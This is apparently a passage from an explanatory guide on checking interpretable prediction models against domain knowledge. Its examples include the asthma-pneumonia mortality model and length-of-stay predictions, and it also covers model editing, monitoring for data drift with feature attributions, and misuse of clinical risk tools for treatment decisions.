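| Accumulated local effects | On average, near real cases | On average, near real cases | Yes, but it may bend because the mix of cases changes | Yes, to within one interval | Only in a two-feature version | Partly, if the intervals and their case counts are shown |
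| Shapley attribution | Relative to the comparison case or average | A share of one prediction, not a rate | No | No | No, it is divided among the features | No |
| Permutation importance | No | As lost accuracy | No | No | Included but not shown separately | No |
| Sobol shares | No | As a share of variance | No | No | Strength only | No |
| Shape functions of an additive model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the pairs in the model | Only if the plot shows where the data lie |

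## How can a user check a model's behaviour against what they know of the domain?

A user can compare a plot of the model's effects with what they expect from the domain. It is best to write these expectations down before looking at the plot. For each feature, the user notes the direction in which it should move the prediction, the shape of the change (steady, levelling off, or a step at some value) and its rough size. They also list the features that should make no difference. Then they look at the plot and go through any differences from what they wrote.

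Suppose the vendor's version of the length-of-stay model also uses the patient's room number. The ward manager's completed sheet might look like this:

| Feature | Expected beforehand | Effect in the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Longer stay, rising steadily, about half a day per ten years | 0.5 days per ten years for elective patients, 0.7 for emergencies | Agrees |
| Emergency admission | One to two days longer at every age | 1.5 days longer at age 50, 2.1 at age 80 | About the right size, but grows with age |
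| Room number | No effect | 0.8 days shorter in rooms 1 to 10 | Disagrees |

The user writes down the expected effects first because people can explain almost anything once they have seen it. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, describe how two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected an additive model at the University Hospital Münster that predicted which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. The team went through 85 plots in four hours and noticed that its members tended to construct explanations without clear evidence. They had agreed beforehand that they could reject a plot if it reproduced a disparity in care, reflected an artefact of the data, contradicted medical knowledge or had no clear interpretation. This is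 close to the procedure above, although the study doesn't describe writing down the expected effects.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) examined a sepsis model built from children's records. The model predicted the lowest risk for children who took about five breaths a minute fewer than is normal for their age. The researchers found this reasonable because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the textbook range suggests. They may be right, but the patients were children, and it is unclear whether anyone would have predicted the shift.

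### Sorting the mismatches

A mismatch may come from an error in the data, the treatment earlier patients received, a real relation the user didn't know about, or the summary itself.

Data errors are often the quickest to check. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found an odd curve for heart rate in a model of deaths from pneumonia. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, but the model did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. The data contained no patients in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered 0 for any heart rate that was normal or unmeasured, and 91% of patients had that value. In Münster, the team rejected five curves for a blood-clotting test because the hospital had since changed how it measured it. Users should also ask how many cases a surprising part of a curve is based on. *RuleMatrix* calls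 this support and lists it among the things experts need to know before they accept or reject what a model has learned.

Past treatment leaves recognisable shapes in risk curves. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, simulated how treatment rules alter these curves and then looked for the same shapes in hospital records. Without treatment, risk should change smoothly as a test result gets worse. If doctors start treatment at a round number, the recorded risk can jump there. If the treatment works very well, risk can peak at moderately bad results and then fall. In intensive care records from one hospital, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower for patients with worse readings, even though high creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys. Use of continuous renal replacement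 therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. A user who sees a curve like this can ask what doctors usually did for those patients. A dip in the middle is less suspicious, since many measurements have a healthy range with higher risk on either side.

The summary can also mislead, as when an average hides opposite effects, and the curves for individual cases will often show whether it has. In other cases the summary is accurate but the model has learned a chance pattern. In the pneumonia model, risk appeared to drop after age 100. Very few patients were that old, and Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting. They could not explain a jump at 86, and suggested training the model on other patients to see whether it came back.

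If none of this accounts for the mismatch, the relation may be real, but the user needs evidence from outside the model to establish that. The ward manager might learn from a colleague that rooms 1 to 10 belong to a short-stay unit, which would explain the third row of the sheet.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known mismatch of this kind came from a large research project in the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's datasets, which Caruana and colleagues reanalysed two decades later, covers 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. It has 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died.

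Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On another of the project's datasets, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers also tested a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

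The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account of the episode, they considered the rule carefully and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals had probably admitted most patients with asthma at once, possibly to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state more confidently that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, and that the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

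Lengerich and colleagues estimate that asthma reduced the odds of death in these data by about 20%, after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors. For example, asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk from 11% to about 9%. A hospital that used the model as intended would therefore be more inclined to send patients with asthma home. But the 9% is the risk for patients who received prompt, aggressive care. Patients sent home partly because of this prediction would miss that care, and their risk would be much higher.

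Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger. Those patients had received the same care, so a model that had learned the pattern would predict their outcomes better than one that hadn't.

The researchers decided against the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair the asthma effect, such as removing the feature or retraining without these patients, but they worried about similar effects that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They used logistic regression instead, where a researcher could see and change the weight on asthma.

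In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with terms for pairs of variables to the same data. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The model's plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted further investigation before removing those effects. That caution seems right, because doctors first inferred the explanation for asthma, and the creatinine example doesn't confirm it, though it shows that treatment can produce such reversals.

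### A feature that never reached the model

The pneumonia models had learned something misleading from their data, but a check against expectations can also expose a fault in the software around a model. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that lets people edit a model's inputs and see the output. In one case study, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how different features affected a model already in production.

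The researcher loaded 2,000 cases, changed values in some of them by hand and reran the model. They then plotted the prediction across each feature's range. They had expected one feature to have a large effect, but its line was completely flat for every case they looked at. They found a bug in the code that stopped the model from receiving this feature when it made live predictions. Nobody had noticed the bug for some time.

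Each line showed a single case, so averaging could not have flattened it. The flat lines were suspicious only because the researcher had expected a slope. A clinician could have expected a slope too and seen the same flat lines, but would have had to ask the vendor to look for the bug.

In another case study, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from an earlier measurement. The older version nearly always gave higher predictions, so the engineer checked its training data. The later measurement in that data was almost always larger than the earlier one, because a bug had swapped the two. A doctor who knew how the measurement normally changes over time might also have found that odd.

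### Prediction and cause

A feature effect describes how predictions vary with a feature, and users who read it as a cause will sometimes reject a good model. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because nobody measured it or staff assumed that it was normal. The model gives these patients a lower risk, which makes sense because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. A physician who wrote "no effect" on their sheet, knowing that skipping a blood test doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, would have had the wrong expectation for the model.

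Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting readable models causally. The curves rest on correlations, and some would change if the developers added or removed other features. For a fair comparison, a user should therefore write down both what they expect a feature to do to a patient and what they expect past records to show about patients who have it, if the two differ. A doctor who knew how hospitals treated asthma might have written "raises risk" for the first and "fewer deaths, because they go straight to intensive care" for the second.

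A mismatch with causal knowledge still matters when someone will use the prediction to decide on the action that produced the pattern. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what will happen without that care, which the data on patients with asthma can hardly show.

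It also matters when someone might try to change the feature, since moving patients into rooms 1 to 10 would shorten their predicted stays but not their actual ones. Lengerich and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which an automated system treats the low risk at extreme creatinine levels as a target and recommends withholding treatment.

Lenders have a further reason to check, because US rules require them to give loan applicants an explanation. A pattern can predict repayment well and still make no sense to an applicant who was refused. Two of the data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns for this reason.

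A non-causal effect is harmless for many other uses. The hospital can plan next week's beds with a model that uses room numbers, as long as the short-stay unit doesn't move.

### Equally accurate models with different effects

A model with good test results may still need this check, as the asthma case suggests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. The test results don't determine which of these models the developer ends up with, and the models may behave very differently when conditions differ from those in the data.

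Suppose the hospital's records include each patient's type of admission and entrance, and that all the emergency patients, and nobody else, came in through the ambulance entrance. One model might add 1.9 days for a 70-year-old emergency patient and ignore the entrance. Another might add the same 1.9 days for the ambulance entrance and ignore the type of admission. Both models make the same predictions for every patient in the records, so they are equally accurate on those records. Their predictions will differ once building work sends elective patients through the ambulance entrance.

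The ward manager can tell the two models apart today by taking one elective patient and changing only the entrance. The first model's prediction stays the same, while the second model's predicted stay increases by 1.9 days. This shows that the second model depends on the entrance, which the manager knows doesn't affect how long patients stay. The test is useful here even though no such patient exists in the data and impossible cases usually weaken a summary.

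Real models differ in less extreme ways. Caruana and colleagues also fitted the pneumonia data with splines, which are smooth curves. The spline model's AUC was closer to logistic regression's 0.843 than to their main model's 0.857, so it was only slightly less accurate than the main model. Its predicted risk rose gradually with age, while the main model's jumped at 67 and 86. A doctor who thinks risk can't jump at a particular age would have good reason to prefer the spline model, though the researchers thought the jump at 67 might be real, perhaps because people lost or changed their insurance when they retired.

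Comparing several accurate models would help reveal problems like the one in the entrance example, because some of the models would probably rely on the type of admission. It would not have helped with asthma, because Lengerich and colleagues found the reduced risk with every type of model they used, so only someone who knew the domain could have recognised the problem.

### Editing a model to match expert knowledge

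Users who find a serious mismatch in a purchased model can report it or stop using the model, but they can rarely change it. In several studies, experts could edit the model, usually an additive one, in which they could redraw one curve without changing the others.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called GAM Changer for this purpose. It shows each curve beside the model's accuracy figures, which it updates after every edit. Two physicians on their team and other researchers used it to revise the sepsis and pneumonia models. In the sepsis model, they smoothed out small dips in predicted risk at high fevers, because a sick child whose temperature fell into a dip might not trigger the alarm. In the pneumonia model, they removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones.

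The edit for patients over 100 reduced overall accuracy by only 0.0004, mainly because it affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. The model now wrongly classified two of those 28 as likely to die. Most of the people affected were women, since women live longer, and overall accuracy would not show this either.

The Münster team removed plots instead of redrawing them. They found problems in 33 of the 85 and rejected 18, including all five that showed pairs of features. The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. Most of the gain probably came from dropping the pairs, because a version with only the 80 single-feature curves had already scored 0.681. Removing 13 of those 80 curves barely changed the AUC. On the team's preferred measure, which suits rare outcomes better, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119, a difference well within the study's margin of uncertainty.

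Editing reduced accuracy more in an earthquake study. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) modelled where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model predicted a lower risk for sites with very shallow groundwater, although saturated soil is more likely to slide. The training data had 21 sites with groundwater that shallow, and only two of them had slid. The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river with ones that fitted the physics, and corrected the related pairwise terms. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. At the test sites, the edits corrected 56 wrong predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong.

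One of the spoiled predictions was for a site 90 metres from the river that shook strongly but did not slide. Only the original model predicted this correctly. Hsiao and colleagues argue that it was right for the wrong physical reason, and that something missing from the data, such as soil type, probably protected the site. If so, neither model is a good guide to the next earthquake. The edited model has more sensible curves, but someone would have to test it on another earthquake before concluding that it is more reliable.

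Experts can also edit a model too much. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, adjusted a model that finds storm clouds in satellite images and found that it performed worse when they tuned its curves too finely. They advise making the first round of changes using only the training data, then checking them on separate data, and never making a large change because of a single case.

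Developers can also impose domain knowledge during training. *ParamBoost* (2026) lets them require that a curve only rises, or bends in only one direction, and restrict which features may interact. These constraints prevent implausible effects from appearing, but they can also hide problems in the data. If Caruana and colleagues had imposed a smooth, sensible curve on heart rate, they might never have noticed that the normal values were missing. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate model first and then letting an expert prune or extend it, which avoids this problem but may make the model less accurate. Experts can also change the training data. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, evaluated a system of this kind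 with 174 healthcare experts and concluded that involving them improved their collaboration with the AI.

A loss of accuracy does not by itself mean that an edit is wrong. Correcting the asthma effect should make the model less accurate on the old records, because it removes a pattern that those records contain. The records also can't show what the correct effect is. Wang and colleagues set it to zero and called this conservative, because the risk arguably should be higher than average. Finding the true effect would require outcomes for patients with asthma who did not receive the extra care, and withholding care to collect them would be unethical.

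### Experts who are wrong or disagree

An expert's expectation may also be wrong. Even the belief that asthma makes a serious infection more dangerous needs qualification. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality among COVID-19 patients in Spain* pooled several studies and found 22% lower odds of death among patients with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients with severe sepsis* found lower mortality among patients with stable asthma, but about four times the odds of dying in intensive care among those having an acute attack. COVID-19 and sepsis are different diseases, and differences in treatment may explain part of these results too. Still, a doctor who wrote "asthma: higher risk" on the sheet would do better to specify which patients they meant.

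The first explanation for unexpected behaviour can also be wrong. When Mitchell and colleagues saw an unexpected spike in their model's curve for dark parts of an image, they thought shadows caused it. A closer look at the images showed that it came from small, low clouds and other dark areas.

Experts also disagree about what to do with an effect they all understand. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, a model of loan repayment. Its score rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, so people with no debt were rated as slightly worse risks. Five said this made sense, because such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still raised the score for applicants with no debt, one because other features would account for inexperience and the other because people shouldn't be penalised for having no debt. Another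 kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

Some of these differences are about values. The physicians who edited the sepsis model gave a high risk to children with extremely low blood pressure readings, even though most of those readings were probably errors, because they would rather have a false alarm than miss a case. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit a prostate cancer screening model in the other direction, since false alarms do more harm there. The Münster physicians had trouble deciding how implausible a curve had to be to justify removing it, and they expected that another team would have chosen differently. One person's sheet can't show such disagreements, so a ward would do well to have two people fill one in separately before either looks at the plots.

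## What can sensitivity information show when the data, the world or the purpose changes?

A ward manager who fills in a sheet of expected effects tests the model against what they know that day. The vendor's formula may then stay the same for years while the hospital changes. The model can stop fitting because different patients arrive, because similar patients now have different outcomes, or because staff start using the prediction for another decision. The model's curves help a great deal with some of these changes but hardly at all with others.

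### When the patients change

Suppose the mean age of the hospital's patients rises from 60 to 65. Each year of age adds 0.058 days to the prediction, averaged over elective and emergency patients, so the mean prediction rises by 5 × 0.058 = 0.29 days, from 3.18 to 3.47. For a ward that admits 100 patients a week, that is 29 more bed-days a week, or about four more beds.

The model may still be right. If older patients do stay longer by the amount in the formula, actual stays also rise by 0.29 days and the average error remains zero. But a monitoring system that compares this year's ages with last year's would raise an alarm, and the manager would have to decide whether it mattered.

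Feature effects help with that decision because they convert drift into days. When an effect is roughly a straight line, the conversion is a multiplication:

change in mean prediction ≈ change in the feature's mean × average effect of the feature

| Change among the ward's patients | Size in standard deviations | Average effect in the model | Change in mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight rises by 15 kg | 1.0 | None, the model doesn't use weight | 0 |
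| Mean age rises from 60 to 65 | 0.5 | 0.058 days per year | 0.29 days |
| Emergencies rise from 40% to 50% | 0.2 | 1.7 days | 0.17 days |

A system that monitors only the inputs would rank weight first, although the change in weight doesn't alter any prediction. One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted something like the last column. It could already compute how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to cross-reference this with the features that affected the model most.

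The zero for weight means only that the predictions haven't changed. If heavier patients stay longer, actual stays on the ward have become longer and the model now underpredicts them. A user who knows that a feature affects the outcome has reason to worry about drift in it even when the model's predictions don't depend on it.

Drift can also move patients into a range where nobody has tested the model. Suppose the developers had few patients over 80, and ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the mean age rises from 60 to 65, the share of patients over 80 rises from about 2% to nearly 7%. The formula keeps adding 0.05 or 0.07 days for each year of age, whether or not real stays lengthen at that rate. The curve alone doesn't show this problem, but a user can see it on a plot that also marks the age range of the original data and the ages of current patients.

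Features can also drift together in a way that no single average shows. Suppose the mean age is still 60 and 40% of patients are still emergencies, but the emergency patients now average 66 and the elective patients 56. The mean prediction rises by only 0.05 days overall, but it rises by 0.42 days for emergency patients and falls by 0.2 days for elective patients. If the two groups use different beds, the manager needs the average prediction for each group.

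### When the world changes

Now suppose the patients stay the same but the hospital opens a faster discharge route for emergencies. The true effect of emergency admission falls by a day at every age, for example from 1.5 days to 0.5 at age 50. Nobody retrains the model, and its curves don't change because they describe its formula. The mean prediction is still 3.18 days, but the model now overpredicts emergency stays by an average of one day and all stays by an average of 0.4 days.

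No analysis of the model and its inputs can detect this, because neither has changed. Detecting it requires recent outcomes, or someone who knows the ward well enough to recognise that the old figure of 1.5 days is out of date.

The curves suggest where to look in the outcomes. Suppose individual stays vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 3 days. The average error over 36 emergency patients then has a standard error of 3/√36 = 0.5 days, so an error of one day is twice the standard error, which is about where a statistician would take it seriously. The ward sees 36 emergencies in about 90 admissions. Somebody who checked only the average error over all patients would be looking for 0.4 days, and would need about 225 admissions to reach the same point. A manager who already doubts the emergency effect can therefore find the error in less than half the time. (It is best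 to group patients by date of admission and wait until nearly all have gone home, since the shortest stays enter the records first.)

Average stay is a poor guide when two things change at once. If the patients' average age rises by five years and the discharge route opens in the same month, the true mean stay falls from 3.18 days to 3.07, which looks like ordinary variation, but the mean prediction rises to 3.47 days.

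#### Comparing curves before and after retraining

Retraining on recent patients brings the change into the model, where a user can see it. If the developers use only patients admitted since the discharge route opened, the new curves should look like this:

| Effect in the model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission at age 50 | 1.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Emergency admission at age 70 | 1.9 days | 0.9 days |
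| One year of age, elective patient | 0.05 days | 0.05 days |
| One year of age, emergency patient | 0.07 days | 0.07 days |

The manager can see that one relation has changed and the others haven't, and can ask whether the discharge route explains the change. An accuracy report would show only that the new model is better. The comparison can also reveal careless retraining. If half the new training data came from before the route opened, the effect at age 50 would be about 1.0 day, which is wrong for both periods.

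Small differences between the curves may be due to chance. With 400 recent patients and the same variation in stays, the estimate of the emergency effect has a standard error of about 0.3 days, so a fall in the average effect from 1.7 days to 0.7 would stand out, but a fall to 1.5 would not. A curve can also change when the world hasn't, because retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different features, such as the ambulance entrance in the earlier example.

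Attributions are less suitable for this comparison. For an emergency patient of 70, the Shapley value for emergency admission fell from 1.08 days before retraining to 0.48 afterwards. That is a fall of 0.6 days, although the effect itself fell by a full day. The two falls differ because Shapley values compare the patient's prediction with the average prediction, which fell by 0.4 days.

#### Predictions that change their own outcomes

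Sometimes using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose nurses start arranging home care early for every patient with a long predicted stay, and those patients then go home sooner. The model now overpredicts their stays because the nurses acted on its predictions. If the developers retrain it on these patients, it will predict shorter stays for similar patients, and the nurses may stop arranging the care that shortened the stays.

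Medical statisticians know this as the prediction paradox. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses it using QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk that British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored that some people in the data started statins during those ten years. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people later took the drug, and their risk without it may not be low. Comparing curves from before and after retraining would show that an effect had shrunk, but not whether the disease, the treatment or the use of the model was responsible. Users who record what they changed in response to the predictions have a better chance of telling these causes apart.

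### Monitoring attributions

Some monitoring systems track attributions over time instead of inputs. According to *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), Lundberg and colleagues (2020) were the first to do this, tracking the SHAP values of a model's features to look for bugs in the software that supplies the model's inputs.

In the hospital model, tracking attributions could reveal a data fault. Suppose a software update causes every emergency patient to be entered into the model as elective. The average attribution for emergency admission, measured against the original patients, falls from zero to −0.68 days. The manager would see a sudden drop on a weekly plot and learn which feature had gone wrong and how many days it was taking off the average prediction. A count of emergency admissions would also reveal the fault, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, the attributions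 would help to separate serious faults from trivial ones.

The comparison group must stay fixed for the average attribution to show drift. When the mean age rises to 65, the average attribution for age rises from zero to 0.29 days. If the software recalculates its averages from the current patients every month, the attribution returns to zero and the plot no longer shows the drift.

#### A test for explanation shift

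Mougan and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical test that requires no outcomes. They compute Shapley values for the new cases and for a set of cases held back from training, then train a classifier to tell from those values alone whether a case is old or new. If the classifier does no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5, they conclude that the model is treating the new cases as it treated the old ones. If it does better, its coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

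Sensitivity information can reveal changes that simpler checks miss. In one simulation, researchers drew 50,000 cases with two unrelated features and another 50,000 in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Each feature on its own had the same distribution in both sets. They trained a boosted-tree model on an outcome that depended on the product of the two features. Comparing the features one at a time showed no sign of a change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while comparing their SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. With so many cases, however, even a slight difference is easy to detect. It would be harder to detect in a hospital ward, which might have only a few hundred cases.

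Mougan and colleagues also show that the input data can change without changing the distribution of a model's predictions. If a model adds two features and the features swap distributions, the predictions keep the same distribution, but the distribution of the attributions changes.

The method should also avoid false alarms from features that the model doesn't use, because their Shapley values are always zero, but a regression fitted to real data rarely gives an irrelevant feature a coefficient of exactly zero. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. A classifier can distinguish two sets of these attributions just as well when the coefficient is 0.001 as when it is 1, so the test may raise an alarm about an effect too small to matter. Drift in a feature that the model ignores might also trigger the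 alarm if the software assigns that feature a nonzero value because it is correlated with one the model uses.

#### Compared with watching outcomes

The table applies four kinds of monitoring to the hospital model, with attributions measured against the original patients.

| What somebody monitors | Mean age rises from 60 to 65 | Emergency stays become a day shorter | Emergencies reach the model as elective |
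|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age up by 5 years | No change | Emergencies down from 40% to 0% |
| Mean prediction | Up by 0.29 days | No change | Down by 0.68 days |
| Average attributions | Age up by 0.29 days | No change | Emergency down by 0.68 days |
| Average error (predicted minus actual) | Still zero | 0.4 days too high | 0.68 days too low |

When the patients age, attribution monitoring raises an alarm even though the model is still right. If ages follow a bell-shaped distribution, the classifier in Mougan and colleagues' test would have an AUC of about 0.64. When the discharge route opens, its AUC would stay at 0.5, although the model is now wrong. Average error correctly shows whether the model still works in all three cases, but it is available only after patients have gone home. The main advantage of attributions is therefore speed, since they could reveal the software fault on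 the day of the update.

Mougan and colleagues cite theorems showing that a model's loss of accuracy can't be predicted without outcomes. They say that their method doesn't overcome this limit but gives engineers hints about what has changed. If outcomes arrive as quickly as they do for length of stay, a monthly table of errors for emergency and elective patients would probably be more useful to a ward manager. The case for attribution monitoring is stronger for loans, where the outcome may take years.

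### How people noticed that deployed models no longer fit

The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020. Covid-19 had made fevers both more common and a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis. As an invented example, suppose 100 patients a week had a fever before the pandemic, and 30 of them had bacterial sepsis. If the virus then adds 200 patients a week with a fever, the share with sepsis falls from 30% to 10%. A model that treats every fever as before would raise about three times as many alarms, and nearly all of the extra ones would be false.

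Attribution monitoring would probably have detected the rise in fevers, but its plot would have looked much the same during a wave of real bacterial infections, when staff would have wanted every alarm. The hospital found the problem through the spurious alarms. Staff treating a patient can often tell fairly soon whether an alarm was justified, so in effect they had outcomes, though perhaps not in a form that a monitoring system could use.

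A Dutch breast-cancer tool lost its fit more slowly. INFLUENCE estimates a woman's risk, in the five years after surgery, that the cancer will return in or near the same breast or that a new one will appear in the other breast. It is meant to help patients and doctors decide how often to schedule check-ups. Its second version used data on women diagnosed in 2007, 2008 and early 2012, when few patients had drug treatment before surgery. *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proportion who had such treatment in the registry data rose from 11% of women diagnosed in 2012 to 21% of those diagnosed in 2016. The second version was unsuitable for these women, so the developers built a third from data on almost 60,000 patients, with separate models for women who had drug treatment before surgery and those who did not.

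Users could not have found this problem from the second version's curves, because they could not vary the missing treatment. A breast surgeon would have known that practice was changing, and could have asked how many patients in the data had received drugs first. Comparing the second and third versions would not isolate the effect of the new treatment either. Van Maaren and colleagues also used more recent patients and added two features, whether screening had found the tumour and whether the patient had immediate breast reconstruction. Any of these changes could alter a curve.

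Moving a model to a new place can have the same effect as a change over time. Van der Vorst, Grimberg and colleagues (2026), in *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, tested the model on 8,548 women treated in Leuven. It generally overestimated the risks, possibly because recurrence was less common there than in the Dutch data. It still distinguished fairly well between women whose cancer did and did not return in or near the same breast, with five-year AUCs of 0.73 for patients who had no drug treatment before surgery and 0.83 for those who did. For cancer in the other breast, the AUC among patients without prior drug treatment was 0.53, little better than guessing, compared with 0.68 in the Netherlands.

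A Belgian oncologist who examined the tool's feature effects would have seen the same curves as a Dutch oncologist. The curves for cancer in the other breast might slope in medically reasonable directions, yet the predictions hardly distinguish one Leuven patient from another. Discovering this took many patients and years of follow-up, because only 86 of the 7,549 women without prior drug treatment developed cancer in the other breast within five years. A single clinic would struggle to check such a rare outcome itself, so it depends on studies like this one.

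### When the purpose changes

A model can also lose its fit when its purpose changes, even if the patients and their outcomes stay the same. Suppose the hospital's discharge office starts using predicted length of stay to choose which patients to phone after they go home, assuming that a longer stay means a greater need for help. The model may be as accurate as before, but patients who leave early because family members have agreed to look after them may need a great deal of help.

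The curves can't reveal this mistake, even if they show perfectly how each feature changes the predicted number of days. The target, the outcome that the developers trained the model to predict, was length of stay rather than need for help after discharge, so no curve can show how far the two differ. To find out, the discharge office would have to compare the predictions with some record of need, such as calls to a doctor in the week after discharge.

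Sometimes the target is a poor choice from the start. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of covid-19 models, discusses models that predict "death or intensive care" among patients in hospital. Their estimates are high both for patients who are likely to die and for those whom doctors in the original data chose to admit to intensive care. If doctors had given priority to younger patients, a curve might show predicted risk falling at the oldest ages. That could alert a user who had read the definition of the outcome, but it would baffle anyone who thought the model predicted death alone.

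#### INFLUENCE and the choice of treatment

The INFLUENCE tool is meant for use after a patient's initial treatment. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 review by Zhao and others applied the tool to decisions about the initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. The paper presents this as an example of misuse by people who can't tell whether an algorithm suits their setting.

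It isn't clear that the mistake affected any patients. *A Scoping Review of Interactive Online Decision Tools*, a conference abstract of the review by Zhao, Jayasekera and colleagues, describes testing calculators on their websites with "pseudo patient characteristics", so the misuse seems to have been in how researchers classified and tried out the tool. The mistake still matters, because the review was meant to guide the development of such tools, and the people who misread this one were specialists.

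The tool's own description may have contributed. Evidencio's *INFLUENCE* page, which hosts the first version, recommends it for identifying patients who might benefit from more or less intensive follow-up "and to aid clinical decision making". The last phrase could cover almost any decision. Van Maaren and colleagues say explicitly that the third version is not for treatment decisions.

Their reason is that doctors had not assigned treatments at random. The third version takes surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy and hormone treatment as inputs, so a doctor could change the entry for chemotherapy and see the predicted risk change. That difference compares past patients who had chemotherapy with past patients who didn't. Doctors chose who belonged to each group, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of chemotherapy, although it would look like it does. Van Maaren and colleagues similarly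 explain the tool's association between immediate breast reconstruction and recurrence. Patients with a favourable outlook are more likely to have a reconstruction, so the association doesn't show that the operation changes the risk.

#### When a correct curve gives bad advice

A heart-disease model that van Geloven and colleagues discuss shows the danger more clearly. Its developers used data on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of its inputs is whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes the medication, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a user changes only the medication entry to "no", the prediction falls to 8%.

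The software calculated this change correctly, but a user who took it as advice would stop the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who take the drug have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model. As with asthma and pneumonia, the difference becomes dangerous when someone uses the model to decide on treatment.

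In another of their examples, a study of more than 17 million British adults found a lower risk of death from covid-19 among smokers than among non-smokers, after adjusting for factors that included lung disease. Smoking causes lung disease, so this adjustment may have hidden part of the harm. The researchers had warned against a causal interpretation, but French policymakers initially misread the result as showing that smoking was protective, and nearly excluded smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

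Removing treatment from the inputs doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Plots of such a model can't show the effect of treatment, because every patient in its data was treated. A doctor could agree with every curve and still learn nothing about what would happen without treatment.

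For these decisions, van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment option, which usually requires causal inference as well as ordinary prediction. *A scoping review of web-based, interactive, personalized decision-making tools* (Wojcik, Kamil and colleagues, 2024) found 54 breast-cancer tools, 43 of which gave no outcomes for specific treatments. One of the other 11 estimates the ten-year risk of distant recurrence with and without chemotherapy. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) similarly reports that most available models in neurology estimate a patient's outlook under the care that past patients received.

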